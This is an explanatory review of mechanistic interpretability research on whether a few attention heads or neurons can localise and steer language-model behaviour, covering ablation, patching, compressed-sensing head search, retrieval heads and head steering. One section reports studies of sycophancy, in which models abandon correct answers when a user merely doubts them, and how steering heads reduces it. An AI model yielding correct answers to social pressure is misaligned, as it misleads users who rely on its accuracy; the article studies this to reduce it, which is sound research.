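# Whether a few attention heads or neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour

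## Attention heads, neurons and what counts as control

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), whose neurons process each token separately. Even a small model has about a thousand heads and several hundred thousand neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, have repeatedly found that a particular behaviour depends on very few of these components, sometimes on three or five heads.

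The search for such components is called localisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes the aim as identifying the layers, components or subspaces whose activations causally relate to a capability or behaviour. Localisation is attractive in practice because, if a few heads produce a model's toxic language, a developer could turn those heads down without retraining the model or changing the rest of the network.

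Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that targeted control of a model's behaviour is now possible through understanding what its attention heads do. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, argue that finding where a model produces a behaviour does not show that anyone can change the behaviour there.

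### The layer as a sum

A transformer maintains a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (the vector that stands for that token in the model's vocabulary), and each layer adds its results to the running total. No layer overwrites the total, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

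Written out for layer $l$ and token $i$, in notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the update is

$$x_i^{l} \;=\; x_i^{l-1} \;+\; \sum_{h} r_i^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h} \;+\; \sum_{u} n_{i,u}^{l}\, w_u^{l}$$

The first term is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The first sum runs over the heads. Head $h$ gives a weight to each token up to and including the current one, extracts some information from each, and averages it using those weights. The result, $r_i^{l,h}$, is a short vector (128 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). Multiplying it by $W_O^{l,h}$, the head's slice of the layer's output matrix, gives a full-length vector to add to the stream. The second sum runs over the neurons, which act after the heads' outputs have been added. A neuron's activation $n_{i,u}^{l}$ is a single number that varies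 with the text, and its output vector $w_u^{l}$ is the same for every prompt.

Textbook descriptions of attention obscure the sum over heads, because they stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head and adding the blocks' outputs gives exactly the same answer, which is why they describe heads as independent and additive. Llama's neurons are gated, so each activation is the product of two terms instead of the output of one function. The activation is still one number multiplying one fixed vector, so the neurons' contributions still add together.

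This form makes it possible to operate on one component. Removing a head deletes one term, which doesn't affect the other heads in that layer because none of them takes that term as input. The same is true of multiplying a head's term by three or adding something to it. Changing one neuron likewise leaves the layer's heads and its other neurons unchanged.

The sum also gives a rough way to read off what a component does to the output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a logit for every token in the vocabulary, that is, a score before conversion to a probability. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so every head and neuron makes a direct contribution to each logit, and one can calculate it. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. (The arithmetic leaves out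 normalisation, a rescaling step that depends on the whole stream.)

The sum does not predict the full effect of an intervention, because the neurons in the same layer and everything in later layers take the altered stream as input and compute something different from it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, argues that adding a vector at one layer changes all the later terms in non-linear ways, so the architecture alone guarantees nothing about the result. Later components may even compensate for part of what an earlier one has lost, an effect known as self-repair. Experiments show that interventions on single components often work, but each new intervention has to be tested.

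### How few is a few

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the dimensions of the Llama 3.1 models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so five heads are about 0.5% of its 1,024 heads. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, and 0.1% of the total of 458,752 is about 459. Five heads and 459 neurons contain a similar number of trained weights, between five and six million out of eight billion (leaving aside the heads' key and value weights). The largest model in the family, with 405 billion weights, has 6.7 million neurons and 16,128 heads, and five heads are about 0.03% of its heads.

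Llama's attention heads are only partly separate units, because the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of key and value weights. These weights determine what a head can detect in earlier tokens and extract from them. Altering one head's output while the model runs changes only that head, but retraining its key or value weights also changes the three other heads that share them.

### Removing, replacing and pushing

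Write $o_c(x)$ for the vector that component $c$ adds to the residual stream on prompt $x$. Zero ablation replaces it with nothing:

$$o_c(x) \;\rightarrow\; 0$$

This is the simplest test and the crudest. Zero has no special meaning to a trained network, and a component that never outputs zero in ordinary use may, when forced to, put later layers in a state that training never prepared them for. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over $N$ prompts, which removes whatever was particular to this prompt and keeps the rest:

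$$o_c(x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} o_c(x_k)$$

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on one other, carefully chosen prompt $x'$:

$$o_c(x) \;\rightarrow\; o_c(x')$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the advantage of patching over zeroing with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A component active on this prompt might be responding to the English language, the statement of a location, or the Colosseum in particular. Zeroing the component disrupts all of these together. Replacing its output with its output from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If the logit of "Paris" then rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark it is. Patching with the Italian version of the original sentence would instead identify components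 that track the language.

When one prompt produces the behaviour and the other does not, the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying from the first into the second tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Steering adds a vector $v$ to an activation $s$, with a coefficient $\alpha$ for its strength:

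$$s \;\rightarrow\; s + \alpha v$$

Here $s$ may be the whole residual stream at some layer or the output of a single head. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on prompts that show some quality, such as honesty, minus the average on prompts that show its opposite. A related method, scaling, multiplies a component's output by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 3$ triples the component's contribution, $\alpha = 0$ is the same as zero ablation, and $\alpha = -1$ reverses the contribution's direction.

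Diagnosis and control use the same tools. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, notes that ablation, patching and scaling work the same way in both. This makes it easy to mistake a finding about what a component does for evidence that it can be used to control the model.

### Necessary, sufficient, steerable, best

A hypothetical model helps to separate the claims. It ends some of its answers with advice to see a doctor. At the point where an answer could stop, the score is the logit of the advice's first token minus the logit of the token that ends the answer, and the advice appears whenever this score is above zero. The score starts at −2. Head A carries forward the information that the question names a medicine, and head B the information that the person asking is taking it. When both pieces of information are present, two neurons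 switch on. N adds 5 to the score and M adds 4. Head C plays no part. The model receives two prompts, one from a patient asking about tablets and one from a traveller asking about trains.

| Intervention | Prompt | Score | Advice appears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tablets | −2 + 5 + 4 = 7 | Yes |
| None | Trains | −2 | No |
| Zero head A | Tablets | −2 | No |
| Copy in A's output from the tablets run | Trains | −2 | No |
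| Copy in N's activation from the tablets run | Trains | −2 + 5 = 3 | Yes |
| Zero neuron N | Tablets | −2 + 4 = 2 | Yes |
| Invert the sign of N | Tablets | −2 − 5 + 4 = −3 | No |
| Add a vector worth −8 to head C's output | Tablets | 7 − 8 = −1 | No |

Head A is necessary but not sufficient. Both neurons stay off without it, but copying it into the answer about trains has no effect because B's half of the condition is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an AND gate, and they show that a researcher who tests only for sufficiency will overlook the gate's inputs.

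Neuron N is sufficient, because it produces the advice even in an answer about trains. But switching N off doesn't remove the advice from answers about tablets, since M keeps the score above zero without it. This is an OR gate, so showing that N can produce the behaviour doesn't show that removing N would stop it. Real models contain something similar, called backup heads.

Inverting N's sign does stop the behaviour, but it may still be a bad intervention. If N also activates on questions about mixing bleach with ammonia, inverting it would suppress a useful warning. A sentence in the prompt asking for no medical advice might stop the behaviour without suppressing that warning. Experiments on N alone can't show whether N is the best place to intervene, because that requires comparing it with alternatives.

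The behaviour never depended on head C, yet adding a vector to its output removes the advice, because any component that adds to the residual stream can be used to shift it. An intervention can therefore succeed at a place that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour.

### What a claim of control has to measure

Showing that a component is necessary for a behaviour is weak evidence that it controls that behaviour. Ablating an entire early layer, for example, will very likely remove both the medical advice and the model's ability to write coherent English. For "control" to be a useful term, an experiment has to report at least four things.

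A claim of control first needs an effect size, preferably given as how often the behaviour occurs before and after the intervention. Changes in logits can mislead because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The effect also needs to be compared with the effect of the same intervention on random heads, because if those work as well, the choice of heads made no difference. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) repeated their interventions on ten random sets of heads. Each set had as many heads as the chosen set, in the same layers, but shared none with it.

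Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues, who study wrong plus and minus signs in multi-step mathematics, applied the intervention meant to correct them to solutions whose signs were already right, and counted how many it made wrong.

Text quality needs to be measured separately because damaging a model can appear to improve its behaviour. For example, a model that produces gibberish will rarely produce toxic text. Logit measurements have the same problem, since a patch that harms the model indiscriminately can lower the score of a wrong answer and be counted as an improvement.

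Last, the effect has to appear on new prompts, because a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt that produced it. Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers and steering direction on 1,000 cases, fixed the criteria for success in advance, and then scored the interventions on 2,253 other cases.

Judged against this list, Kadem and Zheng's case is strong on the size of the effect and weaker on its specificity. It rests mainly on work by Basile and colleagues, who inverted the sign of 32 heads in Mistral-7B, about 3% of the total, and cut toxic outputs by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Inverting random heads, a proper control, produced a median rise of 13% on the first set and a median fall of 5% on the second, so the effect is real. Basile and colleagues also inverted heads associated with the names of countries. Kadem and Zheng write that this reduced performance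 on geography questions and preserved accuracy in other categories, but Basile and colleagues report that performance on the other questions also declined, though more gradually. They attribute this decline to overlap between the two groups of questions.

Kadem and Zheng also list limits that affect their own thesis. One head can serve several functions, so suppressing it may have unintended effects on other behaviour. Ablation mostly tests whether a head is necessary for a behaviour, and results from small models may not hold for much larger ones. The toxicity comparison they cite is between selected heads and randomly chosen ones. It supports the claim that intervening on the selected heads changes what the model writes, but it doesn't show whether this is better than changing the prompt or the training data.

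## Capabilities that fail when a few attention heads are switched off

Early ablation studies found that removing a single attention head usually has little effect. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French translation model. They zeroed each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of those improved it. Removing many heads together did more harm, but they could still remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, an early Google language model, before performance fell sharply.

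In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model. Its BLEU score, which measures translation quality from 0 to 100, fell by 0.15 points. They kept training the encoder as they pruned it, so the remaining heads could have taken over some of what the pruned heads did. The last heads to be pruned tended to have a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

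*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one narrow behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The circuit's heads fall into seven classes. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in logits.

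Completing one type of sentence involved 18% of the model's heads. Ablating all three name movers, the heads that normally write the answer, reduced the full model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. This was an early example of self-repair.

### Five heads for mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that zeroing five attention heads can cut a model's score on a benchmark by up to 60 percentage points while leaving unrelated abilities largely intact. They studied six small open models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, each with 512 to 1,920 heads.

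They measured mathematics with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and code with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For swearing, they wrote 12 prompts, such as a request for expletives to filter out of blog comments, and compared the number of profanities in the answers with the number from the intact model. They also built a rhyming test of 113 prompts. The table gives each model's score, averaged over three runs, before and after the five heads found for that task were removed. The last column gives the largest drop in the average score on four general tests across the four removals.

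| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming | Largest general fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 100 → 27.0 | 41.6 → 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 100 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 47.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 100 → 20.0 | 65.5 → 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 100 → 78.2 | 29.2 → 11.8 | 1.8 |
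| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 100 → 38.8 | 38.9 → 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 26.5 | 2.6 |

The effects are large but vary between models. Switching off five heads removes nearly all of the Qwen models' ability to write code but only about a fifth of the Llama models'. Some results also vary widely between runs. In Qwen-2.5-14B, swearing fell by 33 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30.

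As a control, Bair and colleagues zeroed five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered its score by 6 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MBPP, while zeroing the selected heads lowered it by 41 and 12 points. They report no such control for swearing, rhyming or the other five models. Mean ablation of the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score by 36 points instead of 41, so the drop isn't just a side effect of forcing outputs to zero.

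Switching off the heads found with GSM8K in that model also lowered its score by 60 points on Arithmetic, a separate test of plain sums. This suggests that the heads support mathematics more broadly, not just GSM8K. The result did not hold in Llama-3.2-1B, where switching off the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7.

The evidence that the damage is specific to one capability is weaker. In the conference's lay summary of *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, the team writes that a model without its five mathematics heads can still answer general knowledge questions and produce fluent text. But the four general tests are all multiple choice, so they don't measure whether the model can still write fluently. GSM8K and MBPP do require writing, so lower scores on them could reflect damage to long answers in general rather than to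 mathematics or code. That can't fully explain the results for Llama-3.1-8B, because Arithmetic is also multiple choice. The average also hides some harm. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, from 80.4 to 71.3.

### Finding the heads with few tests

The obvious way to find the heads a capability depends on is greedy search. It switches off each head in turn, reruns the benchmark, and selects the head whose removal lowers the score most. It then repeats the process with that head still switched off. Finding five heads out of 1,024 this way takes about 5,100 evaluations, each a full run through a set of test questions. A faster version tests each head only once, in 1,024 evaluations, and selects the five whose removal lowers the score most.

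Bair and colleagues cut the number further with compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, it works like this:

1. Take 100 GSM8K problems as the test set.
2. Zero a random 2% of the heads (about 20) and record the model's accuracy. Do this 100 times with different subsets, balanced so that each head is off in about the same number of runs.
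3. Fit a regression that predicts the accuracy from the list of heads that were off.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, zero them together, and measure the damage on the full benchmark.

The regression in step 3 is a Lasso, which favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy in run $i$, and let $\Phi_{ih}$ be 1 if head $h$ was off in that run and 0 otherwise. With $m$ runs, the Lasso chooses a baseline $b_0$ and an effect $b_h$ for every head so as to minimise

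$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - b_0 - \sum_h \Phi_{ih}\, b_h\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_h |b_h|$$

The first part of the regression's objective penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises every nonzero effect. The second part is needed because 100 measurements alone cannot determine 1,024 unknown effects. It makes the regression attribute the drops in accuracy to a few heads that were switched off in the runs with low accuracy.

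Theory suggests that the number of runs needed grows as $k \log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads out of $N$. For $k = 5$ and $N = 1{,}024$ that is 5 × ln(204.8), or about 27. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 27 is not a prediction. The team used 100 or 200 runs per task on this model, which gave the following drops, in percentage points:

| Search on Llama-3.1-8B | Evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
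|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single pass | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The comparison overstates the advantage of compressed sensing in two ways. Its drops here are larger than the three-run averages for the same model, which were 40.6, 11.7, 80.0 and 18.3, and the evaluation counts exclude tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads off, then keeping whichever setting does the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the single pass. Compressed sensing does save evaluations when good settings are already known or the model has many thousands of heads.

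### Whether the effects add up

The regression assumes that removing several heads lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Bair and colleagues call this an approximation and treat interactions between heads as noise.

The results show that heads sometimes interact strongly. Removing five heads chosen by repeated greedy search reduced swearing by 28 points more, and rhyming by 16 points more, than removing five chosen in a single pass. If the heads' effects simply added, both methods would have picked the same five. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one head cut swearing from 100 to 18.2, removing a second raised it to 25.0, and after five it was 14.6.

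The method is still good at finding heads that matter a great deal by themselves, but it will usually miss heads that can substitute for each other. Suppose that either of two heads can do a job, like the neurons in the OR gate described earlier, so that accuracy falls only when both are off. With 2% of heads off in each run, a given pair is off together in about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of runs. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 runs is about 4%.

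The list of five heads is also uncertain. With 100 evaluations, compressed sensing recovered on average half of the top two mathematics heads from the single pass and a third of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads account for most of the effect, and that the other three are included to allow for noise in the search. Switching off just those two, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, lowers mathematics performance by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic in the same model had already identified both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

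### Universal heads and the size of the model

Switching off some heads damages almost every capability. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing head 29 in layer 1 lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. The model kept repeating one sentence of its reasoning, or answered every MBPP exercise with the same prime-checking function. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, and found them in the first two layers of all three Llama models and in the first layer of two of the Qwen models.

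Switching off this one head damages mathematics more than switching off all five "mathematics heads" together, so a search for necessary heads will tend to return it. Some searches did, and the team filtered out universal heads before reporting results. That filter partly explains the low collateral damage in their results, but not why so many of the remaining heads were specific.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, perhaps because they have room for more specialised heads. Their table of results supports this only weakly. In the Llama family, the mathematics score falls by 23 points in the smallest model and by 41 in the other two, but the smallest model started from a much lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall shrinks as the models get larger, from 69% to 62% to 52%. Among the Qwen models, the middle one lost the most.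 Better evidence is that five heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model, and that the GSM8K heads carried over to Arithmetic in the two larger Llama models but not in the smallest.

WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A developer might well want to remove this knowledge from a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, no search found heads that could be switched off to do so. Switching off the best five for biology lowered the score from 72.5 to 72.0. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off a single head lowered the biology score from 64.5 to 23.4, about the level of guessing, and had little effect on mathematics or code. But it had the same effect on MMLU, a general knowledge test in the same format. Bair and colleagues suspect that such heads handle the format of the question. If so, the model may still have the knowledge but be unable to pick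 the right letter.

### How many heads a task needs

Bair and colleagues describe the heads they identified as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they kept the task-specific heads, removed most of the others, and got poor results. Methods designed to find everything a task needs return far more than five heads.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They freeze the model and train only the gates, to maximise the probability the model gives to correct answers. They then continue training in two versions, one that slightly pushes every gate to open and one that slightly pushes every gate to close. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open despite the push to close, and interferes with the task if its gate stays shut despite the push to open. If the gate follows the push in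 both versions, the head is irrelevant.

Across ten fits on Llama models with one to eight billion weights, about 53% of heads facilitated mathematics, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for common-sense questions. Many heads changed roles between fits. In Llama-3.1-8B, 25% of heads facilitated mathematics in every fit, compared with 1.4% for syntax. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each perform a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

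Bair and colleagues' list of five heads and Nam and colleagues' figure of a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, or about 260, can both be right. Bair and colleagues rank heads by how much performance falls when they are switched off, while Nam and colleagues count the heads the model uses when it performs well. Two heads that bring in the numbers can be indispensable to a calculation that also depends slightly on hundreds of others.

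Switching off interfering heads instead raises the probability of correct answers. Michel and colleagues had found early evidence of this in four heads whose removal improved translation. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) extends the finding to several families of language models, and reports that ablating a sparse set of heads can significantly improve performance on a chosen task without further training.

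Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for minimal sufficient sets of attention heads in Google's Gemma-9B. They define such a set as the smallest one where, after all its heads are switched off, turning any $K$ of them back on restores a chosen share of the lost performance. To find it, they remove blocks of five neighbouring layers to locate the most sensitive quarter of the network, then test random subsets of heads in those layers to decide which heads to discard.

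"Sufficient" has a weak meaning here, because all the heads outside the set stay on throughout and the set has to restore only 25% of the accuracy lost when the sensitive layers are removed. On a task of telling correct sums from wrong ones, the score was 99% for the intact model and 55% without those layers, so ten heads counted as sufficient if they brought it to 66%. Guessing gives 50%. The score is the accuracy of a separate classifier applied to the model's final layer, so it shows whether the information is present there, not whether the model answers correctly. As with the gates, the selected heads varied between trials, and Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that several equivalent circuits may exist.

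### Retrieval heads

Another approach is to look for heads that do what a task requires, whereas the searches so far switch heads on or off and look only at the score. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, which studied how models find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in thousands of tokens of unrelated material and asked the model about it. A head counts as copying a token when the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the one the model is producing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way.

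Only 3% to 6% of heads in the tested models scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered it far less. A base model and its fine-tuned versions used the same heads, and the correlation between their head scores was above 0.8. Masking these heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to keep referring back to the question, but hardly affected answers given without such steps.

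Wu and colleagues' score only detects literal copying. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in order to produce the name of the person whom the text connects with it. Their method, LOCOS, measures what a head writes. For each token $j$ in the text, they calculate how much the head's output from that token raises the logit of the correct answer $y$:

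$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \left(\alpha_j\, W_O v_j\right)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight that the head gives to token $j$, $W_O v_j$ is the vector it would write if it attended to that token alone, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the answer. This is direct logit attribution, split by source token. A head's score is its total over the needle minus its total over the rest of the text, with the second total rescaled to the needle's length. The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's logit wherever they attend.

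Gema and colleagues tested the heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the needle share few words. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 intact and 0.000 after they ablated its top 50 LOCOS heads. Ablating 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method lowered the score to 0.292, and ablating random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal, so the model had not broken down altogether. Ablating only the top five LOCOS heads had a much smaller effect, lowering the score to 0.321.

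LOCOS selects heads that push up the answer's logit, so removing them is bound to lower it. To check whether this alone explained the damage, Gema and colleagues ablated heads that push the answer up just as strongly but mostly from text outside the needle, and the score stayed near normal. The method's advantage varies by model. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the older method's heads did more damage than ablating the LOCOS heads in two Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten LOCOS heads were also in the top ten from activation patching. Gema and colleagues advise treating the LOCOS heads as important collectively.

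### What the model does instead

Ablation can remove a capability, in the best cases with little measured damage elsewhere. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the capability gone, but it doesn't control what the model does instead. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the sentence to be retrieved recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. This answer was fluent but wrong, and nothing in it showed that the model had failed to find the sentence. Bair and colleagues' swearing score also doesn't show what replaced the swearing, because a polite refusal, a milder word and gibberish all count as zero profanities.

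Nam and colleagues came closer to choosing an outcome. They trained gates on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct so that it could no longer infer a task from examples but could still follow a written instruction for the same task. They fitted the gates on five word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy from examples fell to zero, and accuracy from instructions stayed close to normal for three of the six tasks, but it fell from 98% to 21% on turning singular nouns into plurals. Even where the gates worked, they only selected between two abilities the model already had.

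Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used ablation to improve a model's retrieval. They masked its retrieval heads, collected the worse answers it then gave, and trained the intact model to prefer good answers over these. Across a range of long-text tasks, this worked better overall than masking random non-retrieval heads to produce the worse answers.

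## Steering behaviour through a few attention heads

Switching heads off gives a developer no say in what the model does instead. Steering gives more say, because the added vector has a direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced steering at selected attention heads as a way to make Meta's early LLaMA models more truthful. Their method has four steps:

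1. Run the model on true and false answers, and record the output of every head.
2. Train a probe on each head. A probe is a simple classifier, here one that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true.
3. Keep the heads whose probes are most accurate on answers they were not trained on.
4. While the model writes, add a vector to the output of each kept head, pointing from "false" towards "true".

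In the notation used earlier, where $r^{l,h}$ is the short output vector of head $h$ in layer $l$, step 4 is

$$r^{l,h} \;\rightarrow\; r^{l,h} + \alpha\, \sigma_{l,h}\, \theta_{l,h}$$

Here $\theta_{l,h}$ is a unit vector, and $\sigma_{l,h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. Heads differ in how much their outputs vary, so multiplying by $\sigma_{l,h}$ means the same strength $\alpha$ can be used for all of them. With $\alpha = 10$, the output of each chosen head shifts by ten standard deviations.

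In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score of Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score counts only answers that are both truthful and informative, so a model can't raise it by declining to answer. However, they found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are long outdated and later experiments found that steering randomly chosen heads raised truthfulness about as much. But much of the later work on steering heads uses the same method.

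### Sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used the recipe on models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged each answer with mild doubt, such as "are you sure?". They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after the challenge.

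They trained probes on single heads, on the output of each feed-forward block (MLP) and on the residual stream. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the feed-forward blocks. If the best place to detect a behaviour were also the best place to change it, steering the residual stream should have worked very well. The table shows the steering results, with accuracy on the second answer beside the sycophancy rate (both in per cent).

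| Intervention | Gemma: second answer correct | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: second answer correct | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 40.7 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, heads | 42.7 | 45.1 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, heads | 53.6 | 34.4 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, feed-forward | 39.6 | 43.9 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
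| Probe direction, residual stream | 46.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads halved Llama's sycophancy rate, and no other intervention came close. Steering the same heads in a random direction produced about a third of that fall, so some of the benefit comes from disturbing them at all. The effect in Gemma is much smaller. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA, which would mean that 31 of 90 correct answers flipped with steering, compared with 35 of 86 without it. More than half of Gemma's gain in second-answer accuracy came from wrong first answers that the model corrected when challenged.

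Genadi and colleagues tuned both the number of heads and the steering strength, which gave head steering an extra setting to optimise. But steering more than one feed-forward block did not improve the results. When they steered four of Llama's blocks, accuracy on the first answer fell from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several blocks often produced repetitive text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

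The settings chosen on TruthfulQA carried over unevenly to other questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, but on ARC, a set of science questions, it fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%. In Llama, the truthfulness prompt did about as well as steering on MMLU (58.3% against 58.8%) but worse on ARC (49.6% against 46.7%). These figures concern one kind of sycophancy. Other kinds, such as flattery and echoing a user's opinions, may be separate behaviours spread more widely through the network.

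Genadi and colleagues attribute the heads' better results to where they attend. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering makes the model give less weight to the objection. Adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change where that head attends, so the vector more likely offsets what the head has copied from the text it attends to. Steering often changed only the fact in the model's reply and left the apology in place. One reply about dinosaurs still described the user as "absolutely correct" to question the model, then repeated the original, correct answer.

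The steering direction matters as well as the choice of heads. Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction, as Li and colleagues did, made its first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for truthfulness and sycophancy, and on average the two directions pointed slightly away from each other.

### A readable head may be the wrong one to push

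A probe succeeds if a head's output differs between two kinds of case, even if no later layer uses that difference. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) show in *COMPASS* that this can be badly misleading. They told three models to answer mathematics questions without showing any working, and sorted the answers into right and wrong. For each head, they subtracted the average output before wrong answers from the average before right ones, and used the difference as a "correctness direction".

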